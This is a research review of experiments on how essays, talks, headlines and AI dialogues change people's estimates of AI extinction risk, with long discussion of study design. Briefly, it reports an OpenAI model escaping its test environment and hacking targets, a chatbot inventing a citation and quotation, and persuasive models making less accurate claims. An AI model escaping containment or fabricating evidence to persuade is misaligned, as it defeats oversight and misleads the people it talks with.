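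About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, for the probability that AI will cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range.

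Kestin and Soares calculate that a split of 29 to 6 is 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move up, at the rate observed, than if they were equally likely to move either way. This makes chance a poor explanation but, as they acknowledge, doesn't rule out social pressure. The surveys were anonymous, but people had just spent an hour listening to a speaker who plainly wanted higher numbers. Also, 40 people who answered the first survey didn't answer the second, which would inflate the average change if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip it.

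The audience was also unusually sympathetic. Before the talk, 93% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Sympathetic listeners might be easier to persuade, or their views might change less because most of them already agree.

People who were newer to the topic raised their estimates more. The average increase was 12 points among those who had heard only a little about it, 10 among those with moderate familiarity, and 3 among those who had heard a great deal. The ten self-described experts did not raise theirs (a later section covers how experts respond). But people reported their prior familiarity only after the event, when someone who had just heard many new and convincing arguments may well have decided that they had known only a little before. Asking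 before the event would have avoided this problem.

Alexander's experiment gives weaker support to the same pattern. Participants who were only a little familiar with the debate became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 for all participants. He thought the difference was too small, given the noise, to conclude that newcomers respond more. Only about 2% of his participants had never heard of the debate, so neither study shows how people respond to the first argument they hear about AI risk.

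### When arguments lowered the estimate

In the first round of the AI Impacts polls described earlier, 21 people lowered their P(doom) after reading an argument, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a split this uneven would occur about 1 time in 80.

The arguments in that round came with counterarguments listed underneath. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall, so it suspects that the counterarguments had caused the fall. This is plausible, but AI Impacts compared different rounds of the poll, with different participants, and the first round had only 40 people. A better test would show all participants the same arguments and add the counterarguments for a randomly chosen half.

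One reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply. Something like this happened at Harvard, where Kestin raised objections, Soares answered them, and the audience's estimates rose. The two studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that the replies explain the different results, but an advocate who expects listeners to encounter the objections anyway has a reason to test a version that includes both the objections and the replies.

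The main round had 500 people, eleven arguments and no counterarguments. Of the participants, 20% moved up, 15% moved down and 65% gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no tendency to move people either way, a gap as large as that between 20% and 15% would appear by chance about 6% or 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that the arguments worked, especially as there was no separate group that read nothing.

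The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. People who used buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because buttons marked "<1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. Estimates given on sliders moved more in both directions. A researcher who used buttons for one argument and a slider for another could therefore mistake an effect of the answer format for an effect of the argument. Starting estimates from different studies are also hard to compare, since the Harvard survey used ranges and the Observatory asked for a percentage.

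The control text about music was also flawed because AI Impacts introduced it, like the other texts, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Participants therefore read a warning before they read about music, and those who rated the argument compelling may have meant that it made a good case about music. A text that didn't mention danger would have been a better control.

### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

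Critics of the focus on extinction often say that it distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. If so, advocates who raise concern about extinction could lower concern about these harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to pick the most flattering result afterwards.

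One group saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group saw headlines about its present harms, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. In the third, they gave all three kinds of rating.

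The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. When the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 points, but it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if none were true, they would expect three or four to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Participants were asked how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, the outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi thought this wording might conflate the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

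The results for present harms were mixed:

| Rating of present harms | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How much they would matter (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

After the correction, none of these four effects was significant, though the fall of 0.42 came very close. That fall is the best evidence for distraction in the study, but the third experiment, with 4,800 people, didn't reproduce it.

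The estimate of +0.11 and its p-value imply that the third experiment's data are consistent with effects between roughly −0.2 and +0.4 points, a range that excludes a large distraction effect. The results of the second and third experiments therefore conflict, possibly in part because participants in the second rated only one harm of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them.

The headline experiment counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more about one danger means less about another. It can't test whether concern about extinction will take up parliaments' limited time and newspapers' limited front-page space, as some critics worry. Participants could give both extinction and bias a 9 out of 10 because the survey didn't make them choose between the two.

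In all the groups, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. That fits the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which messages about existential risk came last. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that messages about existential risk can make people take it more seriously, even though it is the risk they take least seriously.

### How large the effects are

The studies used different scales, but we can roughly compare their results by expressing each change as a percentage of the scale's range. A scale from 1 to 10 has a range of nine points, so a rise of 0.5 points is about 6%.

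| Study | What people read or heard | Comparison | Rise | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | A long essay | Before and after | 0.5 points (1–10) | 6% |
| AI Impacts, main round | A short argument | Before and after | 1.3 percentage points | 1% |
| Existential Risk Observatory | An article or video | Before and after | 6.8 percentage points | 7% |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour's event | Before and after | 6.4 percentage points | 6% |
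| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | People who saw no headlines | 0.25–0.28 points (1–5) | 6–7% |

An hour with an author produced about the same change on this measure as five headlines did. The audiences and questions had little in common, so this doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive.

The starting points also matter. The average among the Observatory's participants was low and rose by half, while the Harvard audience's average was already high and rose by about an eighth.

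Most participants gave the same answer both times (65% in AI Impacts' main round and 61% at Harvard). Their views may have shifted slightly, but not enough for them to choose a different number or range, so the whole rise in the averages came from a minority.

### Does the choice of argument matter?

None of the studies so far found that one argument was clearly more persuasive than the others it tested. Alexander's essays did not differ significantly from one another in their effects, nor did Wilson's texts, and AI Impacts had only about 45 people per argument in its main round. Its ranking is still suggestive. The arguments that raised P(doom) most were about human activity getting out of control, such as people using AI as a catastrophic tool. Arguments about AI as a new and hostile kind of agent came next.

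The argument that experts are worried did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because advocates use it so often. One reader noticed that the text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, while the median participant had started at 11%. This likely explains the result, since participants who started above 5% had good reason to lower their estimates. In Wilson's pilot, a text about expert concern ranked second of four, so the poor result may be due to the 5% figure rather than to citing expert opinion in general.

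Vivid examples may make people more concerned about AI risk. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia rated their concern before and after reading a story about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about identifiable individuals raised it more than those about statistical victims. The post attributes the difference to vividness, although a caption in one copy says that readers found the stories about individuals less vivid, which contradicts that explanation.

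Wording seems to matter less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to read articles that described AI systems in human terms or the same articles without those terms. For instance, one version said that nobody understands how the models "think", and the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The study measured 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control and views of AI's effect on society. The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. Small effects, or effects that build up over years of reading such language, remain possible.

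Hou and colleagues also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of articles about catastrophic risks, to check that a single reading could change views at all. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI, the outcome closest to existential risk.

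The Doomsday results compare readers only with their own earlier answers. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues also asked different questions before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions about safety testing led to more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. Comparing the Doomsday group with readers of the other packets, who answered the same questions, would largely solve this problem.

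A real incident may persuade people who aren't persuaded by warnings. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups of American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026, using dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction while they listen. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants in the first round heard that people should worry because Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

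Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or the news in the intervening weeks, could have contributed to the effect. Participants in the first round had supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate who wants a law passed may not need to change anyone's view of extinction first.

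Public awareness is also changing during these studies. When the Existential Risk Observatory first asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction, over 90% did not mention AI or anything like it. In its later report, *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, nearly a quarter mentioned it. A message that was news to most people in 2023 may be familiar to many of them now. Engagious could separate the effect of its new script from such changes by randomly giving half of its next participants the executives' warnings and the other half the story of the incident. Both groups would need to take part in the same week, with the rest of the script unchanged.

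## Do repeated or longer interventions do more than a single message?

Most studies so far gave people one text or video and asked for their view a few minutes later. Outside a survey, people hear about AI risk many times, and an advocate who wants to convince an adviser like Ruth can plan several meetings. He could send her the same essay again, follow it with a different one, or answer her objections in conversation. All three are loosely called repetition, but rereading the same essay gives Ruth nothing new to consider, while a conversation can address whatever is stopping her from agreeing.

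### The same message again

Repeating a message can help at first and then backfire. In experiments published in 1979, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty had students hear the same argument one, three or five times in a row. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell, a decline advertisers call wear-out. The students' objections first decreased and then increased. Five hearings in one sitting is much more concentrated than anything an advocate would try, so the result is little help in estimating how many essays over a year would be too many.

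In field experiments, fading can matter more than wear-out. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised when the incumbent's television ads started in each media market and how many ran there. They polled about 1,000 voters a day. The ads strongly affected voting preferences, but the effects soon disappeared. Under those conditions, a campaign has to keep repeating its ads just to maintain their effect. A short-lived effect may be enough for an advocate who needs support on the day of a vote, but not for one who wants people to stay worried about AI.

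### How to randomise a sequence

Suppose a researcher wants to know what essay B adds for people who have already read essay A. She can have each participant read one text this week and another next week, and randomise both choices separately between an essay and a placebo. After the second text, everyone rates their concern about AI on a 10-point scale. The averages might look like this:

| First week | Second week | Average concern |
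|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Placebo | 5.0 |
| Essay A | Placebo | 5.2 |
| Placebo | Essay B | 5.5 |
| Essay A | Essay B | 5.5 |

B raises concern by 0.5 points among people who haven't read A, but by only 0.3 points among those who have. The average carryover from A to B is the difference between these two effects:

(5.5 − 5.2) − (5.5 − 5.0) = −0.2.

The table also shows that 0.2 points of A's effect remain after a week. If the researcher adds a group that reads A twice and compares it with the group that read A and then the placebo, she can measure how much the second reading adds.

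The drawback is that she needs more people, because the carryover estimate combines the random errors of four averages instead of two. Under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size calculations, detecting a carryover of 0.2 points takes about 4,900 people in each of the four groups, or about 1,800 per group with a good pretest.

If she compares a one-day gap between essays with a one-month gap and surveys everyone right after the second essay, the two groups will answer about a month apart, with different news about AI. She can avoid this by giving everyone the second essay and the final survey on the same day, and randomising only how long before that day they read the first.

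The number of messages has to be randomly assigned too. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with an AI model once a week for four weeks. Each person kept the same topic and model, and reported after every session how far the conversation had changed their opinion. The study provides a detailed record of how people respond to repeated conversations. But of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four sessions, and the final dataset contains 770 of them. People who enjoyed the conversations or found them convincing may have been more likely to stay. *Talk2AI* could have measured what the extra sessions added by randomly assigning some people to one session and others to four, then surveying everyone at the end, including those who quit.

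An advocate usually chooses his next message after seeing how the last one worked. A researcher can test this choice by taking people whose views didn't change after reading message A and randomly assigning half to read A again and half to read message B. The comparison shows which follow-up works better, on average, for people who resisted A, which is close to what the advocate needs to know about Ruth.

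### Conversations on the doorstep

In deep canvassing, a campaigner asks voters about their own experiences, listens without judging, and shares personal stories. Broockman and Kalla tested the method in Miami (*Science*, 2016). Canvassers talked with voters for about ten minutes about prejudice against transgender people, while a control group talked about recycling. The conversations about prejudice reduced it, and the effect was still there three months later.

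In later field experiments, published in 2020, Kalla and Broockman tested what made such conversations work. Conversations about unauthorised immigrants that used only arguments had no effect on voters' attitudes. When canvassers and voters also exchanged stories without judgement, attitudes improved for at least four months, though the effect was small (0.08 standard deviations). This could be a reason for advocates to rely less on arguments about AI, but it isn't obvious what an equivalent conversation about AI risk would contain, because many voters have a story about being judged or excluded and few have one about losing control of a machine.

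### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

By contrast, experiments in which people talk to AI models suggest that facts and arguments can change minds. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that such dialogues made believers in conspiracy theories considerably less confident in them, and that the effect was undiminished after two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they investigated why. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained their reasons. A model condensed the theory into a statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The participant then discussed the theory with a model that argued against it, and rated the statement again.

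In one experiment with 903 people, the average rating fell from 80.5 to 65.9 after the dialogue. It fell by only 1.4 points in a control group that chatted with an AI about an unrelated subject, and by 11.8 points in a group that read a single message from the model instead. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may have added a good deal or nothing.

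However, the model wrote its single message as a reply to the participant's reasons, which it had already seen. The result suggests that once an advocate knows Ruth's objections, one letter answering them may achieve most of what a conversation would. It doesn't show how well an essay written for a general audience would do.

In the other experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the dialogue at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds, calling the exchange a debate, or halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference. But when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so the other features could still have smaller effects.

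People who had heard many arguments against their theory before the study changed their minds about as much as people who had heard few. Those who thought the earlier arguments had been weak changed less. Bad arguments may make people less receptive to good ones (a carryover effect), or people who are hard to persuade may tend to find every opposing argument weak. The researchers asked about these past arguments but didn't assign them, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

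### What does a conversation add?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI dialogue. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

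Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than a message from the same model, a 41% larger effect. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. The messages therefore had about 71% and 66% of the conversations' effects. Both figures fall within the range that Costello and colleagues estimated, so the two studies are compatible, although one emphasises that conversation works better and the other that a single message works nearly as well.

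It isn't clear how much of the advantage comes from answering people's objections. A nine-minute conversation usually contains far more information than a 200-word message, and information seems to matter a great deal. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing did worse than those told only to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Giving models information about the participant to tailor their arguments, such as the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, added only 0.4 points on average. Answering objections may still matter, because participants could raise them during the conversation even if the model had no information about them beforehand.

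A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving some people a transcript of someone else's conversation. These readers would get the same information, but in reply to another person's objections. If they changed their minds as much as the people who had the conversations, the extra information would explain the advantage.

The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI model rated 81% of the claims accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, that share was 62% when it was instructed to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. Across models built on Llama, an openly available family, choosing the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive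 raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. More likely, a model pushed to produce many claims gets more of them wrong. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable, since among models given the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

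### Can people do as well as the models?

The models' results might overstate what a human advocate could achieve in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants in the UK discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, elite competitive debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, professional canvassers by 6.9, and ordinary members of the public by 4.7. The debaters had helped to choose the issues and had done about eight hours of paid research on them.

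The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write short messages and wait as long as a debater would, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The models then did no better than the same debaters did after eight hours of coaching. Since people speak faster than they type, a human advocate might be at less of a disadvantage in person.

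Human persuaders who said they relied mostly on stories, values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. This seems to conflict with the deep canvassing results, but the canvassers in Miami met people at home and talked about prejudice, while these persuaders typed to strangers about policies.

The researchers also tested whether conversations could change what people do. After a chat about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, conversations with professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and conversations with an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

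### How long the effects last

Several studies of single essays or conversations surveyed their participants again later:

| Study | What people read or discussed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | An essay on AI risk | 1 month | About two-thirds |
| Chen and colleagues | College tuition, with an AI | 5 weeks | 58% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | A political issue, with an AI | 1 month | 36–42% |
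| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024 | A conspiracy theory, with an AI | 2 months | All or nearly all |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | A policy, with an AI | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human canvassers' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the AI and the canvassers no longer had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

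The changes in conspiracy beliefs may have lasted longer because the AI had rebutted the specific evidence behind those beliefs, and people had no particular reason to find that evidence convincing again. Opinions on policy depend on many other things, including what friends and political parties say. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a small study of about 50 people, found that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements was still present after two weeks. The two-week result only just reached statistical significance, so the study is weak evidence that such effects last.

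Fading also seems to slow over time. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, compared with 14% in the 2026 study. The comparison is rough because it combines two studies with different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change may last.

These rates of decay give an idea of what repeated conversations could achieve. Suppose each one moves Ruth by e points, and a share r of the total remains when the next one begins. After n conversations, the total effect is

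e + er + er² + … + erⁿ⁻¹ = e(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of the effect remains after a month, monthly conversations bring the total shift to 10 points, then 14, then 15.6, and never more than about 16.7. The second conversation provides most of the possible gain beyond the first, and later ones mainly keep the effect from fading.

The calculation assumes that every conversation moves her as much as the first. But the advocate may answer her main objection in the first meeting and have less to offer in the second. Or she may need time to think before a second conversation can persuade her. The 2026 study calls this an open question and recommends testing whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

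### What this means for AI risk

The closest randomised study included conversations about AI, but not about extinction. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 people in the United States talked to an AI model for about ten minutes. Three-quarters of them discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest discussed travel. Six of the topics were about how AI chatbots should behave, such as how human-like they should be. The models had no instruction to persuade. Even so, opinions on both the chatbot topics and the political ones tended to move in the same direction as they had in earlier deliberative polls, in which people study balanced materials, discuss the issues in groups and question experts. The researchers found no such pattern among people who discussed travel.

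A short conversation can therefore shift views on AI policy in much the same direction as a longer and more demanding process. But those views were about how companies should design a product that most people have seen. Arguments about extinction concern systems that don't exist yet, and there are fewer checkable facts to support them. If AI dialogues persuade people through facts, they may change P(doom) less than they change political opinions or belief in conspiracy theories.

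A long event can also make it hard to tell which part worked. At the Harvard event, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience only at the beginning and end of the hour. The opening talk may have produced the whole change, or the discussion afterwards may have been essential. A short survey between the two, given to a random half of the audience, would have helped show which.

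No published randomised trial seems to have tested a conversation about extinction from AI. The direct evidence comes from a chatbot that answers questions and objections about the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) reported 24 ratings of the chatbot's replies, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The median was 5 and the average 4.46, apparently out of 10.

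These ratings can't show whether the chatbot changes minds, because there was no control group and the scale combined how helpful a reply was with how far it had persuaded the reader. At least one person gave a zero because they already agreed, while some AI safety researchers gave positive ratings, although they presumably hadn't changed their minds either. Visitors also chose whether to leave a rating, and MikhailSamin acknowledged that those who did might not be typical. He later added that people who had arrived through ads gave the same median rating and a noticeably higher average, but he didn't say how high.

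One user also found that the chatbot had cited a paper for a 69% figure and a quotation that weren't in it, and had given links that didn't work. MikhailSamin replied that the site warned about invented links, that such mistakes were very rare, and that most conversations were about arguments, not survey results. Visitors may still miss the mistakes that do occur. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that participants were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

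A better test would be fairly easy to run, because the chatbot already attracts visitors through ads. After someone clicks, the site could randomly show them the chatbot, a fixed page with the same main arguments, or a conversation about something else. It could then ask everyone for their P(doom), and again a month later. Because the site would assign people after the click, the ad platform couldn't send different kinds of people to each version.

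## Does asking people for their view before the argument change the result?

Anyone who runs such a test has to decide whether to ask people for their P(doom) before the argument as well as after it. A good pretest greatly reduces the number of people the test needs, but answering it may also make people more or less responsive to the argument.

A participant who has just put the risk of extinction at 10% may want her next answer to agree with that. This consistency pressure makes the argument look weaker than it is. Or she may guess from the repeated question that the researcher hopes for a higher number, and give one to be helpful. This demand effect makes the argument look stronger than it is. The pretest might also start people thinking about extinction before they read anything, which could make them more receptive to the argument or leave the argument with less to add.

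### The Solomon four-group design

In 1949, the psychologist Richard Solomon proposed measuring the pretest's influence by randomising it along with the message. A random half of the participants answer a pretest, and within each half the researcher randomly assigns people to the essay or a placebo. She then calculates the essay's effect separately in each half and subtracts one from the other:

influence of the pretest = (essay − placebo, with pretest) − (essay − placebo, without pretest).

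The two placebo groups differ only in whether they had the pretest, so comparing them shows whether the question moves people by itself.

Suppose the essay truly raises concern by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. The table shows two results that the researcher might get in the pretested half:

| | Average after placebo | Average after essay | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretest | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
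| Pretest, with consistency pressure only | 5.0 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| Pretest, with consistency pressure and demand | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose an argument shifts views by 0.5 points among people who were not asked for their view first. If asking first only makes people want to stay consistent with their earlier answer, and this lowers the effect by 0.1 points, the half of the sample that was asked will show an effect of 0.4, and comparing the two halves will reveal the bias. But if asking first also raises the effect by 0.1 points, because people guess what the researcher wants and go along with it, that half will show an effect of 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. The researcher will then find no difference between the halves, although both biases are present, because the design measures only their sum.

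The cancellation does no harm if she only wants the essay's effect in this one study. But she may conclude that pretests are harmless and use one at a talk where the speaker's admirers fill in the forms. If demand adds 0.3 points there instead of 0.1, she will measure an effect of 0.7.

She would also need a very large study to detect a bias of 0.1 points. Under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size calculations, each of the four groups would need about 13,300 people, even if she used the pretest answers to reduce the noise in the two groups that gave them.

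### How much pretests change effects

Many political scientists long avoided asking for people's views before showing them a message, because they worried that people would stick to their first answer or give the answer the researchers seemed to want. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs across six experiments. Some designs asked for people's views before and after a message, and one gave each person both versions of a question. The effects tended to be the same as when people were asked only once, and the estimates were much more precise. By January 2025, at least 88 studies had cited the paper to justify asking people more than once.

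A larger test did find a bias. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six experiments on 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in all six, giving their view only afterward in two experiments, chosen at random, and both before and after in the other four. Asking beforehand made the effects about 20% smaller on average, with a plausible range of 11.5% to 28.5%. For example, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it in all three panels. In one panel, support rose 11 points on a 100-point scale when people weren't asked beforehand and 7 points when they were.

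Only three of the six experiments used a true pretest, in which people answered a question, read something and then answered the same question again. Those experiments are the closest to a test of an AI-risk essay. In these three, the effect was smaller with the pretest in all nine combinations of experiment and panel, by 21% on average. In the other three, people answered two differently worded questions, and the results were less consistent.

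The two papers are more compatible than they seem. Jordan and colleagues had nearly ten times as many observations, and a smaller study can easily miss a 20% reduction in an effect. Their 20% is also a net figure. They note that the biases may work in opposite directions, so consistency pressure could have reduced the effect by more than 20% while demand effects partly offset that reduction.

Some evidence suggests that consistency pressure was involved. After the three experiments with a pretest, participants said whether their view had changed since they first answered. Among those who described their own answers correctly, the pretest reduced the message's effect by about 54%. Among those who got it wrong, the pretest made almost no difference, as one would expect if people can only be consistent with an answer they remember. But the message influenced who got it wrong, because people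 whose answers had moved had more change to report. The two groups may therefore have differed in other ways, and Jordan and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

People often don't notice they have changed their answer. Of those who gave a different answer the second time, half said their view had not changed, and another 11% said it had moved in the opposite direction.

### Do participants try to please the researcher?

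The political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson tested for demand effects in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019). They repeated five types of experiment with more than 12,000 participants and told a random selection of them what the researchers hoped to find. This did not change the experiments' results. Even participants who were offered money for answers that fitted the hypothesis did not consistently give them.

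This is good evidence that anonymous people in online surveys don't adjust their answers to help a researcher. It is weaker evidence for questions about AI risk, where the person asking is often someone the respondents know and like. Participants in an online panel have little reason to care whether a political scientist's hypothesis is right, but a blogger's regular readers might care whether his is, and an audience that has just spent an hour with a speaker might care whether the speaker's is.

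### Alexander's readers with and without a pretest

Alexander worried about both biases when he tested his essays on AI risk, so he gave only about half of his participants the pretest. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he reports that the two halves changed in the same ways, and he combined them for the rest of his analysis. Since he also had a placebo, his experiment contained all four of Solomon's groups.

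He gives no separate figures for the two halves, and the experiment was too small to show whether the pretest changed the essays' effect. If participants' answers varied as much as assumed earlier, comparing the effect in the two halves would reliably detect only a difference of about half a point or more, which is as large as the entire average rise. Comparing the final answers of essay readers with and without a pretest is more sensitive but would still usually miss a difference smaller than about a quarter of a point. A pretest that shrank the effect by a fifth, as in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, would change it by only 0.1 points.

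Combining the halves because they look alike is also risky. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, study a closely related habit. When each participant gets both versions of a message in random order, researchers often test whether the two rounds give different effects and combine them if the difference isn't significant. If τ is the true average effect and carryover makes the second round measure τ + δ, the combined estimate is

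½[τ + (τ + δ)] = τ + δ/2.

A larger sample makes the researcher more confident in the estimate but doesn't remove the δ/2 error. The same formula applies to Alexander's two halves if τ is the effect without a pretest and δ is the pretest's influence.

Liu and Zhang show that the test for distortion (δ) usually has less power than the test for the message's effect. For example, one of Clifford and colleagues' experiments, in which 453 people answered on a three-point scale, could reliably detect an effect of 0.20 points, but only a distortion of at least 0.34 points. If a researcher used the distortion test to decide whether to combine the rounds, their 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only 92% of the time if there was no distortion, and 43% of the time if the distortion was 0.19 points.

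They recommend that researchers instead report how large the distortion would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Suppose a study with a pretest finds that an essay raises concern by 0.5 points, with a standard error of 0.1. The result would stop being significant only if the pretest had added more than about 0.3 points. Readers can then judge whether the pretest could plausibly have added that much, even if its exact effect is unknown.

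### The politeness objection

When a commenter suggested that Alexander's readers were being polite, Alexander replied that the half without a pretest "didn't know what number to raise their estimates from". The commenter answered that leaving out the pretest wouldn't help, since people may be more willing to endorse a claim simply because the person in front of them is arguing for it, even if they haven't given a number before.

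The commenter is right about the Solomon design, which can only detect demand effects that the pretest creates. If politeness accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 points in both halves, the effect is 0.5 points with or without the pretest, and subtracting one from the other gives zero.

Alexander hoped to survey people again after a year. By then they might have forgotten which essay they had read, but he could still work out their group from their birth date. If the groups still differed, politeness towards a forgotten essay couldn't explain it. Two readers replied that they expected to remember their essay. Even if most people did forget, a real effect might have faded too, so finding no difference wouldn't show that the original rise came from politeness.

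The commenter also wondered whether the result would hold if someone "less beloved" ran the study. Alexander could have tested this by having a polling firm give the same essays to a random half of his volunteers, without mentioning him. If the essays had a much smaller effect in the firm's half, some of the rise in concern on his blog would probably have been due to him. He could also have used Mummolo and Peterson's method by telling some readers that he expected the essays to lower their concern.

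### Whether to use a pretest

A pretest is still worth having for most tests of AI-risk messages. If it shrinks a half-point effect to 0.4 points, the researcher needs about 220 people per group rather than the 140 she would need if the effect didn't shrink, but without a pretest she would need 390. Jordan and colleagues recommend pretests in most cases, though the later version of their paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, recommends them in "many".

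A pretest's advantage is smaller in large studies that aim to measure the size of an effect. In simulations by Jordan and colleagues, a pretest halved the standard error but shrank the effect by a fifth. For a half-point effect like the one here, the pretest gave a more accurate estimate with about 400 people in total. With about 1,600, the two designs were equally accurate, and with more people, a study without a pretest would be more accurate. Jordan and colleagues also advise caution on very sensitive topics, where answering twice might put more pressure on people to give an acceptable answer.

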